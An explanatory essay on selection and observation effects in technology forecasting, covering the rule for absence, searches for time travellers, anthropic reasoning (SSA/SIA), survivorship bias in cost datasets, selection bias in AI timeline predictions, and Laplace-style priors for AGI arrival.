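# Selection and observation effects in long-range technology forecasting

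## When is not seeing something evidence about future technology?

Technology forecasting is the attempt to estimate whether a technology will ever be developed, and when. Careful forecasters give a technology timeline, which is a probability distribution over the date of arrival that includes some probability of "never". A hypothetical timeline for commercial fusion power could put 20% on arrival before 2040, 50% on arrival from 2040 to 2100, and 30% on later or not at all. The spread over dates matters because different dates call for different preparations. Shulman's slides, *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, distinguish the probabilities of having software that could learn almost any human task in 2040, in 2100 and in 3000. Arrival by 2100 would bear on climate change, while the year 3000 is mostly of theoretical interest.

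A forecaster can extrapolate from the prices, output and performance of a technology already on sale, but there is no such record for a machine that nobody has built. *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas 2024) makes the same point about catastrophes that would come from hypothetical new technologies, for which there is little evidence. People who still want a number therefore turn to more unusual evidence. Some of it consists of absences: no machine of the relevant kind has appeared so far, no catastrophe has ended human history, and astronomers have found no alien civilisations. Other evidence consists of facts about observers, such as how many people have lived before now, or how late in the Earth's history a species able to make forecasts evolved.

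Arguments from not having seen something are easy to make because they require no laboratory or inside knowledge of the technology. But the forecaster may have had little or no chance of seeing anything else, in which case it is unclear how strongly the observation supports the forecast.

### The rule for absence

Take some hypothesis H, and suppose that people have looked for a trace of its truth and found nothing. The detection probability, d, is the chance that they would have found a trace by now if H were true. If H is false there is nothing to find, and (leaving false alarms aside for a moment) the search is certain to come up empty. An empty search therefore has probability 1 − d if H is true and probability 1 if H is false. The ratio of these two numbers is the likelihood ratio, which measures how many times more probable the evidence is on one hypothesis than on another. By Bayes'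 theorem it multiplies the prior odds:

odds of H after finding nothing = odds of H before × (1 − d)

Suppose the odds of H start out even and the detection probability d is 0.9. If someone looks and sees nothing, the odds fall to 0.1 to 1, so the probability of H falls from 50% to about 9%. If d is 0.01, the odds fall only to 0.99 to 1, and the probability to 49.7%. The saying that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence is therefore wrong as a general claim, though it is very nearly right when d is small.

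If the prior is strong, the probability can remain substantial even after a good search fails. Someone who starts at 90% ends up at about 47% after a failed search with d = 0.9. Weak searches add up if they are independent. A hundred failed searches with d = 0.01 multiply the odds by 0.99 a hundred times, or by about 0.37 in total. But if all hundred would miss the thing for the same reason, the other ninety-nine add hardly anything to the first.

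False alarms require a small correction. If a search has some chance f of producing an apparent sighting when H is false, the multiplier becomes (1 − d) / (1 − f), where d is now the chance of any apparent sighting, real or false, when H is true. If a search raises alarms constantly, whether or not there is anything to find, its alarms are uninformative.

The difficult term is d. For most future technologies, it is zero for direct traces, because a power station that opens in 2090 leaves no mark on the world today. The fact that nobody has built one yet can still affect a timeline, but only with assumptions about how the chance of success changes from year to year. A machine for travelling into the past would be an exception, because its users could appear before its inventors were born. Looking for them now would test whether engineers will build such a machine in any later century. This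 makes it a good first case, whether or not it is likely to be built.

### Visitors from the future

General relativity has solutions that contain closed timelike curves, paths through spacetime that return an object to its own past without it ever moving faster than light. In *Chronology protection conjecture* (1992), the physicist Stephen Hawking proposed that the laws of physics prevent such curves from forming. He argues mostly from relativity and quantum theory, but at the end he adds as "strong experimental evidence" that nobody has met "hordes of tourists from the future".

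On 28 June 2009 Hawking turned the remark into an experiment by holding a party for time travellers, described in *The day Stephen Hawking threw a time traveller party* (Walfisz, 2023). The Space.com article *Stephen Hawking's Memorial Might Have Time Travelers in Attendance* reports that he sent the invitations only the next day and expected copies to survive for thousands of years. Nobody came. Sending the invitations late guarded well against false alarms, since it would have been hard to explain without time travel how a guest knew when and where to turn up. It did little to raise the chance of detecting time travellers if they existed, because a traveller would have had to come across the invitation in some later century, want to go, and have a machine that could reach that room on that day.

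Nemiroff and Wilson (2013), in *Searching the Internet for evidence of time travelers*, looked for "prescient" text, meaning words on the internet that nobody could have had reason to write at the time. This test is less demanding than expecting a time traveler to appear in person. A good search term had to be a name that came into use between January 2006 and September 2013, that meant only one thing, and that people would probably still remember far in the future. They chose Comet ISON, which a network of telescopes discovered in September 2012, and Pope Francis, who in March 2013 took a name no earlier pope had used. Any mention of either name before those dates would be a candidate.

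Much of the work was finding sources with trustworthy dates. Google returned a surprising number of pages that looked prescient, partly because old news stories carried recent advertisements. Facebook let users backdate posts, but Twitter did not, and its search reached back to the first tweet. The two names appeared there hundreds and thousands of times respectively, always after the event, except for one tweet that advertised a blog post using the term "Pope Francis". Nemiroff and Wilson read the post and judged it to be speculation.

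They also considered that a traveller might leave a search query instead of a statement. Nemiroff is an editor of Astronomy Picture of the Day, a NASA website, and could read the logs of its search engine, so the pair searched the queries from January 2006 to March 2009 for "ISON". To check the method, they also searched for M31, the catalogue name of the Andromeda galaxy, which typically appeared several times a day. "ISON" appeared a handful of times, always as a misspelling or in an unrelated context.

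Finally, in September 2013, they posted a public request for a tweet or an email dated no later than August 2013 and containing one of two hashtags. One meant that the sender could change the past, the other that the sender could not. They had searched for the "can change" tag before making the request and found nothing, so its later appearance with an earlier date would have meant that their own past had changed. They waited until after the request to look for the "cannot change" tag, because in a history that nobody can alter, a message could already have been there unread. No message of either kind arrived.

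Nemiroff and Wilson call this perhaps the most comprehensive search to date, but say it is not proof. Travellers might be unable to leave traces, might hide them well, or might have no interest in that comet and that pope. In the rule for absence, all these doubts lower d, which is a product of several chances. Suppose, for illustration, that backward time travel will one day exist, that there is a 10% chance that it can reach our period, a 50% chance that anyone who can reach it comes and goes online, a 10% chance that such a visitor uses one of the chosen terms, and a 90% chance that the search finds the result. Then d is 0.0045, and the odds of future time travel fall by less than half a percent. The M31 check was a sensible precaution, but it bears only on the last factor, which is already the highest of the four.

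The factor most in doubt is whether a time machine could reach the present at all, and Hawking's 1992 paper gives a reason for doubt that weakens its own closing line. The paper considers engineers who, starting at some initial moment, warp spacetime inside a limited region until closed timelike curves appear. Hawking notes that even if they succeeded, they could not travel back to before that moment, because that part of history is already fixed. Wormhole machines also cannot reach any time before their own construction. In the 1999 lecture *Space and Time Warps*, Hawking offered this limit as a possible explanation of why no tourists have arrived. The limit does not hold in the rotating universe Kurt Gödel described in 1949, where closed timelike curves exist without anybody building them, but the real universe expands and shows no sign of such rotation.

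If a machine cannot reach back before its own construction, then d is zero for every machine that people have yet to build, and the empty party is no evidence about any of them. Someone who is unsure which physics is right can give equal probability to three cases: nobody ever travels back in time, people build machines that can reach any date, and people build machines that can reach back only to their own construction. If d is 0.9 for machines that can reach any date, the weights after an empty search are 1, 0.1 and 1. The total probability of time machines drops from 67% to 52%, and nearly all that remains belongs to the limited kind. A forecaster who asks only whether there will be time machines could easily miss that the search is evidence against only one of the two kinds.

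The same point limits a more recent test. Awad (2026), in *Why the Future Isn't Trading*, argues that Hawking's party had almost no chance of success, because a traveller can only follow a closed curve that exists, and there is no reason to expect one to pass through a particular Cambridge college. Prediction markets, in which people trade contracts that pay a dollar if some event happens, cover far more times and places. A greedy traveller who knew the outcome of an earthquake or a temperature reading would trade until the contract's price stood at one dollar or zero from the day it opened, and would have no reason to hide, since the trade cannot affect the earthquake. Awad finds no contract with this price pattern among hundreds of thousands. This raises d for machines that can reach any date, given Awad's further assumptions that the traveller wants money, has access to the market, and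 makes trades that land in our own history rather than a parallel branch. But every contract so far has closed too early for machines that reach back only to their own construction, so the large number of contracts adds no evidence about them.

Jackson (2025), in *Where Are All The Tourists From 3025?*, explains the absence of time travellers in a completely different way. Jackson sorts possible histories by the number of time machines that people ever build in them. Travellers disturb history, and each disturbance can raise or lower that number by one. Disturbances come faster when there are more machines. If the number reaches zero, nobody is left to disturb anything, and history stops changing. Since Jackson also assumes a maximum number of machines, the process ends at zero with probability 1, and people who do not travel experience only the history in which it ends. The result depends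 heavily on its premises, above all that travellers can rewrite history and that the process can stop only at zero. In Jackson's model, physics permits time machines and they are affordable to build, so the missing tourists are no evidence that time machines are impossible. But technology timelines are about whether people will actually build something, and the model implies that nobody ever builds a time machine in the history people live through.

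### The net with six-inch holes

Statisticians speak of a selection effect when a method of observation can detect some outcomes but not others. *Anthropic Bias* (Bostrom, 2002) gives the standard example, taken from the astronomer Arthur Eddington. Someone uses a net to catch a hundred fish in a pond, and all of them are longer than six inches. Is that evidence that the pond has no smaller fish?

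One hypothesis is that there are no small fish, and another is that half the fish are small. If the net takes a random sample, the chance of a hundred large fish in a row under the second hypothesis is one half to the hundredth power, or about 8 in 10 million trillion trillion, so the catch almost rules that hypothesis out. If the net has six-inch holes, every small fish slips through. The catch is then certain to be all large fish under either hypothesis, so the likelihood ratio is 1. This is the rule for absence with d equal to zero.

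A filter of this kind spoiled the *Literary Digest*'s forecast of the 1936 US presidential election. The American magazine polled voters and predicted a large win for Alf Landon over Franklin Roosevelt, but Roosevelt won by a landslide. Bostrom explains that the magazine had taken its addresses mainly from telephone books and motor vehicle registries, and that poor voters, who strongly favoured Roosevelt, often had neither a telephone nor a car.

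In these examples the filter is an instrument. Bostrom reserves the term *observation selection effect* for a filter that nobody can remove, because there can be no data unless someone exists to have it. The person reasoning could then have observed only some of the outcomes. For instance, nobody can find in their own past an event that would have prevented them from existing. Researchers call the set of such events the anthropic shadow.

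Observations that have passed through such a filter can still be useful evidence, and if we know how the filter works, so can what is missing from them. Sandberg's *Observer selection effects* retells an example from the Second World War, when analysts counted the bullet holes in aircraft that had returned from combat to decide where to add armour. The statistician Abraham Wald advised putting it where the returning aircraft had no holes, since aircraft hit in those places had presumably not come back.

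Thomas makes the general point with a second version of the fishing story. In the ordinary version, Sarah fishes with a net that has six-inch holes and catches only fish longer than that, so she learns almost nothing about small fish. In the second version, she knows that somebody carefully designed the net to catch every fish in the pond. A designer with that aim would not have left six-inch holes if the pond had small fish, so the holes are strong evidence that it has none.

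Some made-up numbers show where the evidence comes in. Sarah knows two things: the size of the holes and the contents of the catch. The probability of both together, on any hypothesis about the pond, is

P(six-inch holes) × P(only large fish, given six-inch holes)

with both terms taken on that hypothesis. The right-hand term is 1 whether or not there are small fish, because the net could not have held them. In the ordinary version the left-hand term is also the same on both hypotheses, as nobody chose the net with this pond in mind, and the likelihood ratio is 1. In the designer version, let the chance of six-inch holes be 50% if the pond has no small fish and 1% if it has some. The ratio is then 50, and someone who started at even odds should now be 98% confident that there are no small fish. The catch contributed nothing to this. All of it came from the holes.

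Thomas adds that Sarah's ordinary conclusion depends on her knowing about the holes, not just on the holes being there. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that her net has six-inch holes or a fine mesh, and compares "no small fish" with "half are small" as before. If there are no small fish, she is certain to catch a hundred large ones in a row. If half are small, the probability is about one half, nearly all of it from the chance that her net has six-inch holes. The catch therefore doubles the odds that there are no small fish. If she then inspects the net and finds large holes, the odds go back to where they were.

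Sarah could not have caught a small fish in any of these versions. If an observation were worthless whenever no other evidence was possible, she would have to draw the same conclusion every time, and plainly she should not. Thomas concludes that she should go by what her total evidence supports, and that it is not important in itself that this evidence could not easily have been different. In a similar example from Thomas, David seeks out ten hundred-year-olds who eat a Mediterranean diet and notes that none of them has had a fatal heart attack. That is no evidence for the diet, because he would probably have found ten such people even if the diet were quite unhealthy. If he had picked ten people at random in their youth and all of them had then lived to a hundred, that would be good evidence.

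The same distinction applies to the missing time travellers. Someone may argue that their absence proves nothing because none could have reached us. What this implies about future machines depends on why none could. If each machine can reach back only to the time it was built, the obstacle is like an ordinary net and has no bearing on whether anyone will build a machine later. If Hawking's conjecture is true and closed timelike curves can never form, the obstacle rules out later machines as well.

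### Ten rooms or a thousand

To apply the rule for absence, or any likelihood ratio, we need the probability of the evidence under each hypothesis. This is straightforward to assign in the fish example, but much less so when the evidence is that the person reasoning exists, or exists at one place and time among many. Philosophers have two leading ways to assign the probability in such cases, and they conflict.

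*How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) introduces observation selection effects with a story called God's Coin Toss. God tosses a fair coin. On heads, God creates ten people, each alone in a room, in rooms numbered 1 to 10. On tails, God creates a thousand people, each alone in a room, in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. The people know all this but cannot see or talk to one another. One of them discovers that their room is among the first ten. What probability should that person give to heads?

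The Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA) is the principle that people should reason as if they were a random member of the observers in their reference class who actually exist. The reference class is the set of observers from which a person treats themselves as a random sample: all humans, say, or all intelligent beings. Here, let it be everyone God creates. Before reading the room number, the person has no reason to favour either side of the coin, and heads has probability 1/2. On heads, a random member of the class is certain to be in one of the first ten rooms. On tails, the chance is 10 in 1,000, or 0.01. So

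P(heads) = (1/2 × 1) / (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 0.01) = 100/101

or about 99%.

The Self-Indication Assumption (SIA) adds a further principle: given that one exists, one should favour hypotheses on which more observers exist, other things being equal. Following Shulman and Bostrom, the name SIA here covers SSA and this addition together. Their recipe is to take the ordinary probability of each possible world, multiply it by the number of observers in it whose situation is indistinguishable from one's own, and rescale so that everything sums to 1. Before reading the room number, that means 1/2 × 10 for heads against 1/2 × 1,000 for tails, so tails is a hundred times as probable. On learning that the room is among the first ten, the person counts again. Ten people are in that situation if the coin fell heads, and ten if it fell tails:

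P(heads) = (1/2 × 10) / (1/2 × 10 + 1/2 × 10) = 1/2

Under both principles, reading the room number multiplies the odds of heads by 100. The principles differ on how probable heads was before the person read the number.

| Principle | P(heads) before the room number | P(heads) after learning it is 1 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| SSA, reference class of everyone created | 1/2 | 100/101 |
| SSA, reference class of people who have learned that they are in rooms 1 to 10 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
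| SIA | 1/101 | 1/2 |

The middle row is a problem for SSA. If the reference class includes only people who have found themselves in the first ten rooms, then every member is in that position however the coin fell, so the discovery changes nothing. SSA's answer therefore moves from 99% to 50% depending on the choice of reference class, and nothing in the story determines that choice. SIA avoids this because the weight a wider reference class gains from its extra members is exactly cancelled by the smaller share of the class in one's own situation. But SIA has a different problem, which is that it strongly favors worlds with many observers. Shulman and Bostrom point out that under SIA, anyone who gives even a tiny probability to a world with infinitely many observers like us must end up certain of it.

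The difference between the two principles is easier to see without people in the example. *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning* (Burock 2025) replaces them with balls, and the same substitution works for the numbered rooms. Suppose someone tosses a coin, puts ten numbered balls in a box for heads or a thousand for tails, draws one at random, and gets number 7. The probability of heads is 100/101, as with SSA. Now suppose someone tosses the coin many times, fills a box after each toss, tips all the boxes into one heap, and draws a number 7 from the heap. About as many 7s come from heads boxes as from tails boxes, so the probability that this one came from a heads box is 1/2, as with SIA. There is no paradox, because the right answer depends on how the ball was drawn.

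Nobody can ask that about people, because no mechanism selected one from a set of possible observers. Burock quotes Bostrom conceding this, and concludes that SSA and SIA are guesses about an unspecified selection process, with no special authority just because the objects are observers. That diagnosis seems right, but it doesn't offer a replacement to forecasters who have to reason from their own position.

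Neither principle is generally accepted. Shulman and Bostrom describe the questions as difficult and unsettled, and recommend considering the results of both principles. The person in one of the first ten rooms would then keep two probabilities for heads, 99% and 50%, and note which assumption each one comes from.

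## Which past technologies and forecasts do forecasters get to see?

Most selection effects in forecasting arise because people keep better records of successes than of failures, not because some outcomes leave no one to observe them. Mutual funds are a well-studied example. Managers tend to close funds that do badly, and closed funds disappear from commonly used databases, so the average return of the funds still listed overstates the average for all funds. *Survivorship Bias in Emerging Market Small-Cap Indices* (2026) reviews the estimates. Brown, Goetzmann and Ross calculated in 1995 that leaving out the closed funds inflates average returns by 1 to 2% a year, and Carhart found in 1997 that most of the apparent tendency of good funds to stay good disappears after correcting for the omission.

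Economists could measure survivorship bias in fund returns because the funds that closed had left records elsewhere. But nobody keeps a comparable register of technologies that people tried to develop and abandoned.

### Technologies that lasted long enough to measure

Whether the absence of failed products from the data matters depends on what the forecaster wants to predict. Suppose a hundred new products go on sale, and half of them get cheaper every year. Those fifty all stay on the market for a decade, but only ten of the others do, because buyers lose interest in the rest. A researcher who needs ten years of prices will find 60 products, of which 50, or 83%, got cheaper. That figure is correct for a product that has already lasted ten years, because the data include only products that lasted that long, but for one that went on sale last week the correct figure is 50%.

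Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, assembled records for 62 technologies, including transistors, aluminium and beer. They used whatever data were available, provided the unit stayed the same and the records covered both cost (or price) and production for at least ten unbroken years. They then tested six formulas by hindcasting, which means fitting a formula to the data up to some past year and comparing its forecasts with what happened next. Wright's law, under which cost falls by a fixed proportion whenever cumulative production doubles, did best. A generalised Moore's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage every year, was close behind.

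Nagy and colleagues measured forecast error as the logarithm of the ratio between predicted and actual cost, and found that the square root of this error grows by about 0.025 for each extra year of forecast. Using data through 2009, they forecast that household solar electricity would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected error range of 3 to 12 cents, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents.

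Nagy and colleagues do not discuss technologies that failed in their main text. They do say that including many independent datasets helps to make any biases random instead of systematic, but a larger sample does not help if every item in it has passed through the same filter. Eddington's fisherman would have learned no more from a thousand fish than he did from a hundred. Nagy and colleagues also mention that annual production rarely falls much in their database. That could be a general fact about technology, but we should also expect it if products whose sales collapsed seldom left ten years of data.

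Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, used much the same source and put the forecasts on a firmer statistical footing. Their method takes the average yearly change in the logarithm of cost over the last few years and assumes that it will continue, with random shocks that accumulate. In the simplest version,

expected squared error = K² × (τ + τ²/m)

where K is the typical size of the yearly shocks, τ is the number of years ahead, and m is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The first term comes from future shocks and the second from having misjudged the trend. With m = 5, as in most of their tests, the bracket is 10 at five years and 100 at twenty, so the typical error is about three times as large at twenty years. The actual squared errors were about twice what this version predicts. The fit became good once Farmer and Lafond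 allowed a shock in one year to carry over partly into the next.

They started with 66 technologies and kept 53. They wanted to study technologies that were improving, so they dropped 13 whose costs showed no statistically significant fall, among them crude oil, refined cane sugar and nuclear electricity, which had become more expensive. They applied this test to each technology's whole record, so the hindcasts use information that a forecaster partway through the record would not have had. This may not weaken the claim that trends persist by much, since extrapolation might have predicted nuclear power's rising costs too. But we cannot use the 53 to estimate how often costs fall. Even among the 66, which had all lasted long enough for somebody to collect their prices, a fifth failed the test.

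The length of the data further limits which technologies can be used to test long forecasts. A test at twenty years with m = 5 needs 26 years of data, and only nine of the 53 technologies have that much. Farmer and Lafond found no significant bias up to eleven years ahead. Beyond that, progress was slightly slower than forecast, but they had much less data. They got similar results when they repeated the analysis with random halves of the 53, which suggests that they don't depend heavily on any single technology. This check can't show how technologies missing from the list would have changed them.

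For solar panels, evidence of this kind seems sound enough. Farmer and Lafond put the chance that panels will cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013 at about 5%. The trend comes from solar's own 34-year record, and the other technologies are used to check the error bars. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, extended the approach to Wright's law with 51 technologies from the same improving set. Way, Ives and colleagues (2022), in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, used a method validated on more than 50 technologies to conclude that a fast move to green energy would probably save trillions. Solar power was already an improving technology when they wrote, but these databases can't be used to estimate how likely commercial fusion is to become one. Some of the same researchers recognize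 the general problem in *The need for better statistical testing in data-driven energy technology modeling* (Baumgartner, Way and colleagues), which lists data selection bias among the field's unsound practices.

### Searching for sudden jumps

A database of steadily falling costs could give the impression that technology never advances in sudden jumps. The research project AI Impacts looked for such jumps to help judge whether AI might make one. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020) measures the size of a jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. For example, suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago, had been rising by two units a year, and is now 800. The 200-unit gain equals 100 years of progress at the earlier rate, but it took only five years, so the jump is 95 years.

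The researchers gathered candidates from their own knowledge, online searches and other people's suggestions. Discover reported that they offered between $50 and $500 for strong examples. They then looked for a measurable trend behind each candidate, preferring those with data. Across 38 trends they found 88 jumps of more than ten years, including 39 of more than a hundred. Ten events produced a jump of more than a hundred years that clearly broke with a well-established trend. Nuclear weapons, for example, advanced the energy released per weight of explosive by about 7,000 years.

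Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, contained at least one of these large, clear jumps. That share is not a good estimate of the next technology's chance of one. If there were 1,000 comparable trends and the search had found all twelve that jumped, the true share would be 1.2%. AI Impacts therefore treats its figures as a loose upper bound. The true figures could still be higher, because the researchers followed some trends for only part of their history and may have missed jumps. The size of a jump also depends on the curve it is compared with. The steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in warship size, but only 11 or 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic one.

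The list shows that large jumps happen. Its cases without a large jump are also useful, because people had picked them as likely jumps. Eli Whitney's cotton gin was only 10 to 25 years ahead of its trend, and AlexNet, the famous 2012 image-recognition program, was less than ten years ahead, though that trend had just two years of earlier data. Eighteen of the 38 trends had no jump of even ten years, which is stronger evidence that jumps are uncommon than the same result would be for randomly chosen trends.

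### Whose forecasts reach the record

People choose careers partly by what they expect to succeed. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* argues that AI researchers are therefore likely to be more optimistic than equally well-informed outsiders. It argues that researchers working directly on artificial general intelligence (AGI), software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person, are likely to be more optimistic still. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* argues that people are also likely to announce early dates more often than late ones, and estimates that this makes the median public prediction earlier by less than a decade.

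Selection can distort a record even when every forecaster is honest and unbiased. *The Cost-Benefit Fallacy* (2021), a study of 2,062 public investment projects, points out that governments tend to build projects that look good on paper. If ten equally good proposals have random errors in their cost estimates, the ones that look cheapest will be approved and will, on average, overrun their estimates. The proposals with overestimated costs will not be built, so their errors will be missing from the record.

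The best-known collection of AI predictions is now mostly of historical interest. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, drew on 257 predictions made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. They tested the joke that experts predict AI will arrive at the end of their own lives and found that the data did not support it, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death. They found more support for the joke that AI is always about twenty years away, as about a third of the predictions they labelled expert put it 16 to 25 years ahead.

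They also reported that experts and non-experts made indistinguishable predictions, a finding that does not stand. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, showed that they had misread a spreadsheet column. It recorded whether a prediction rested on expert authority, not whether an expert had made it, and some people appeared on both sides. Armstrong then sorted the predictions by the predictor's field:

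| Predictor | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The data are sparse, but selection by optimism would produce this pattern. We would also see it if AGI researchers knew more, and we cannot distinguish the two explanations using the predictions alone.

Surveys help reduce the bias from publicity, because the organisers decide whom to ask before they know the answers. AI Impacts (2015) expects surveys to weaken most of these biases, but not the bias from who enters the field. Organisers also can't control who replies. Researchers who worry about AI may be keener to answer, but enthusiasts may be too. The direction of the error is therefore unclear.

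The newest large survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025), reports answers from 2023. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, the survey's median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, thirteen years earlier than in a survey one year before. The median for full automation of labour was 2116, down from 2164. Differences in wording alone can move the answers by ten to fifteen years. Central estimates from prediction markets and from models based on computing power fall in the 2030s. These differences between questions and methods are larger than AI Impacts' estimate of the effect of publicity, and the survey answers are already three years old in a fast-moving field.

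Another option is to choose forecasters for their past accuracy. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* describes an earlier tournament that included both subject experts and superforecasters, who have excellent records on mostly short-range political and economic questions. The two groups disagreed most about AI, so the choice of panel partly determines the forecast. There is little evidence that skill at forecasting short-range politics carries over to long-range technology.

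### Forecasts that cannot have failed yet

A track record could show which forecasters to trust, but only some forecasts have had time to fail. Statisticians call an observation censored when the study ends before the outcome is known. If fifty people in 2000 predicted some machine for 2020 and fifty predicted it for 2060, and nobody has built it by the end of 2026, then the first fifty forecasts were wrong and the other fifty are censored.

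| Forecast | Status in 2026 | Error if it arrives in 2030 | Error if it arrives in 2070 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Failed | 10 years too early | 50 years too early |
| 2060 | Open | 30 years too late | 10 years too early |

Every forecast that can be scored so far has failed by predicting the machine too early. If the machine arrives before 2040, the optimists will still have been closer than forecasters who gave later dates, so these failures don't show that the optimists were worse forecasters.

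Armstrong and Sotala found that 15 AI predictions that had already failed looked much like the rest, and suspected that newer predictions shared the same faults. But a prediction made in 1970 that AI was 75 years away could not have failed by 2012. The failed group could therefore contain only fairly short forecasts, which weakens the comparison. Sarma and colleagues still list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

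Forecasts that give probabilities can be partly scored before the whole period they cover has passed. If one timeline gave the machine an 80% chance of arriving by the end of 2026 and another gave it 10%, the probability of it not arriving by then was 20% under the first and 90% under the second, so its absence favours the second by a likelihood ratio of 4.5. Two timelines that give the same probabilities up to 2026 get the same score, even if they differ widely about the following century.

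Fixing the sample in advance prevents people from leaving out failures later. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* took a similar approach by checking the breakthrough technologies that *MIT Technology Review* had publicly picked, and judged the magazine's forecasts poor. A published list includes the picks that failed, but it still omits any technology the editors did not think worth naming.

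Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with waiting times, can also use unfinished cases. Suppose a complete list contains 100 technologies that people began developing in 1980. By 2026, 40 have arrived and developers are still working on the other 60. The 40 successes took an average of 20 years, but the median wait for all 100 must be longer than 46 years because fewer than half have arrived.

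The method needs the complete list, which historians of technology rarely have. It also usually assumes that cases that can no longer be tracked had the same prospects as those that remain, but developers often abandon a project because it looks hopeless. And it does not show whether the remaining 60 will arrive next year or never. For a single machine that nobody has built, there may be no suitable list, so a forecaster has to make an assumption about whether and how the chance of success changes over time, as in Laplace's rule, which estimates that chance from the number of failed attempts.

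## What does the failure to build a technology so far say about when it will come?

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised the rule of succession to work out how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if they know only that it has risen every day so far. Forecasters can apply the same reasoning to an event that has not happened yet by counting the years without it.

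### From failed years to a forecast

Treat each year of effort as a trial in which engineers succeed with some probability p, the same every year. Nobody knows p, so Laplace starts from a uniform prior, on which p is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. For any particular value of p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. By Bayes' theorem, the weight on each value after those failures is proportional to (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of success next year is the average of p under these weights, with both integrals running from 0 to 1:

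P(success next year) = ∫ p(1 − p)ⁿ dp / ∫ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = [1 / ((n + 1)(n + 2))] / [1 / (n + 1)] = 1 / (n + 2)

So the chance is 1/2 before anyone has tried, 1/3 after one failed year and 1/12 after ten. It is as if two imaginary trials, a "virtual success" and a "virtual failure", had come before the first real one.

To look further ahead, multiply the chances of failing in each successive year. Most of the terms cancel, and the chance of m more failures after the first n is

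(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

*Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, Davidson's 2021 report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, applies this to AGI. Researchers usually date the field of AI from a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College, which gives 64 years without AGI by the end of 2020. The chance of AGI in the next year is then 1/66. The chance of no AGI in the next 16 years is 65/81, or about 80%, which leaves about a 20% chance of AGI by the end of 2036.

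### Why the simple rule fails

Davidson calculated this figure in order to reject it. With n = 0, the rule implies that the people at Dartmouth should have expected AGI within a year with probability 50%, and within ten years with probability 91%. Anyone in 1956 could have known that the first-year figure was too high, because ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year. Lowering that figure also lowers the later ones, so 20% by 2036 is too high as well.

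*Rethinking Laplace's Rule of Succession* attributes the problem to the uniform prior, which gives the same weight to a p between 0 and 0.0001 as to a p between 0.3456 and 0.3457. But many processes succeed only in rare circumstances, so we should expect very small values of p to be more common.

The rule's early predictions also depend on the unit of time. The chance of AGI in the first decade is 91% with one-year trials, 83% with two-year trials and 99% with one-month trials. Nothing about AI research makes any of these units the right one. The choice matters less as the record of failure gets longer. With one-month trials, there were 768 failures by the end of 2020 and there are 192 more trials by the end of 2036, which still gives a 20% chance of AGI in that period.

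Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, remove the dependence on units altogether. In their example, two seismologists have watched a region for ten years without an earthquake. One treats the decade as a single trial and gets a 2/3 chance of no earthquake in the next decade. The other counts ten trials of a year each and gets 11/21. If they divide the decade into ever shorter periods, the answer approaches 1/2. In general, after a time T without any success, the chance of none in a further time t approaches

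1 / (1 + t/T) = T / (T + t)

For AGI this is 64/80, so the chance of arrival by 2036 is again 20%. (Gott's rule, which predicts how long something will last from its present age, leads to the same formula.)

This fixes the units but is still too optimistic early on, giving a one-year-old field a 50% chance of success in its second year. Sevilla and Erdil warn that their rule still contains a virtual success, and that it will do badly when we have good reason to expect a long wait and have watched for only a short time. For such cases they recommend building the extra knowledge into the prior, as Davidson does.

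### Davidson's four inputs

Davidson keeps the idea of repeated trials but lets the forecaster choose four things that Laplace's rule fixes. The first-trial probability is the chance of success on the first trial. The number of virtual successes determines how fast the forecaster becomes more pessimistic as failures accumulate. The start date is when failures begin to count, because earlier ones carry little information about later chances. The definition of a trial could be a year, or some amount of research or computation. If the first-trial probability is 1/N and there are v virtual successes, then after n failures

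P(success on the next trial) = 1 / (N + n/v)

Laplace's rule is the case N = 2, v = 1.

The first-trial probability makes the most difference, and Davidson estimates it by comparing AGI with four groups of other achievements. The most relevant group is ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field has set out to build. Davidson lists 11 successes, with a median completion time of 75 years. Because the list leaves out failures, Davidson allows for selection bias with a conservative estimate of 1/300, or a 25% chance of success in a century. The rate at which mathematicians settle notable conjectures suggests about 1/170, but conjectures have less in common with AGI. The other two groups give upper limits. Developments that transformed work and society have been rare, which suggests a figure below 1/130. If scientific fields are now trying to build ten transformative technologies,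 a figure much above 1/100 for each would imply more successes per decade than seems credible. Davidson calls all four arguments fairly weak and settles on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as the central value.

Now the calculation can be repeated with N = 300 and one virtual success. After 64 failures, the chance for the next year is 1/364. The chance of 16 more failures is

363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379 = 363/379 = 95.8%

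so the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 is 4.2%, about a fifth of Laplace's figure.

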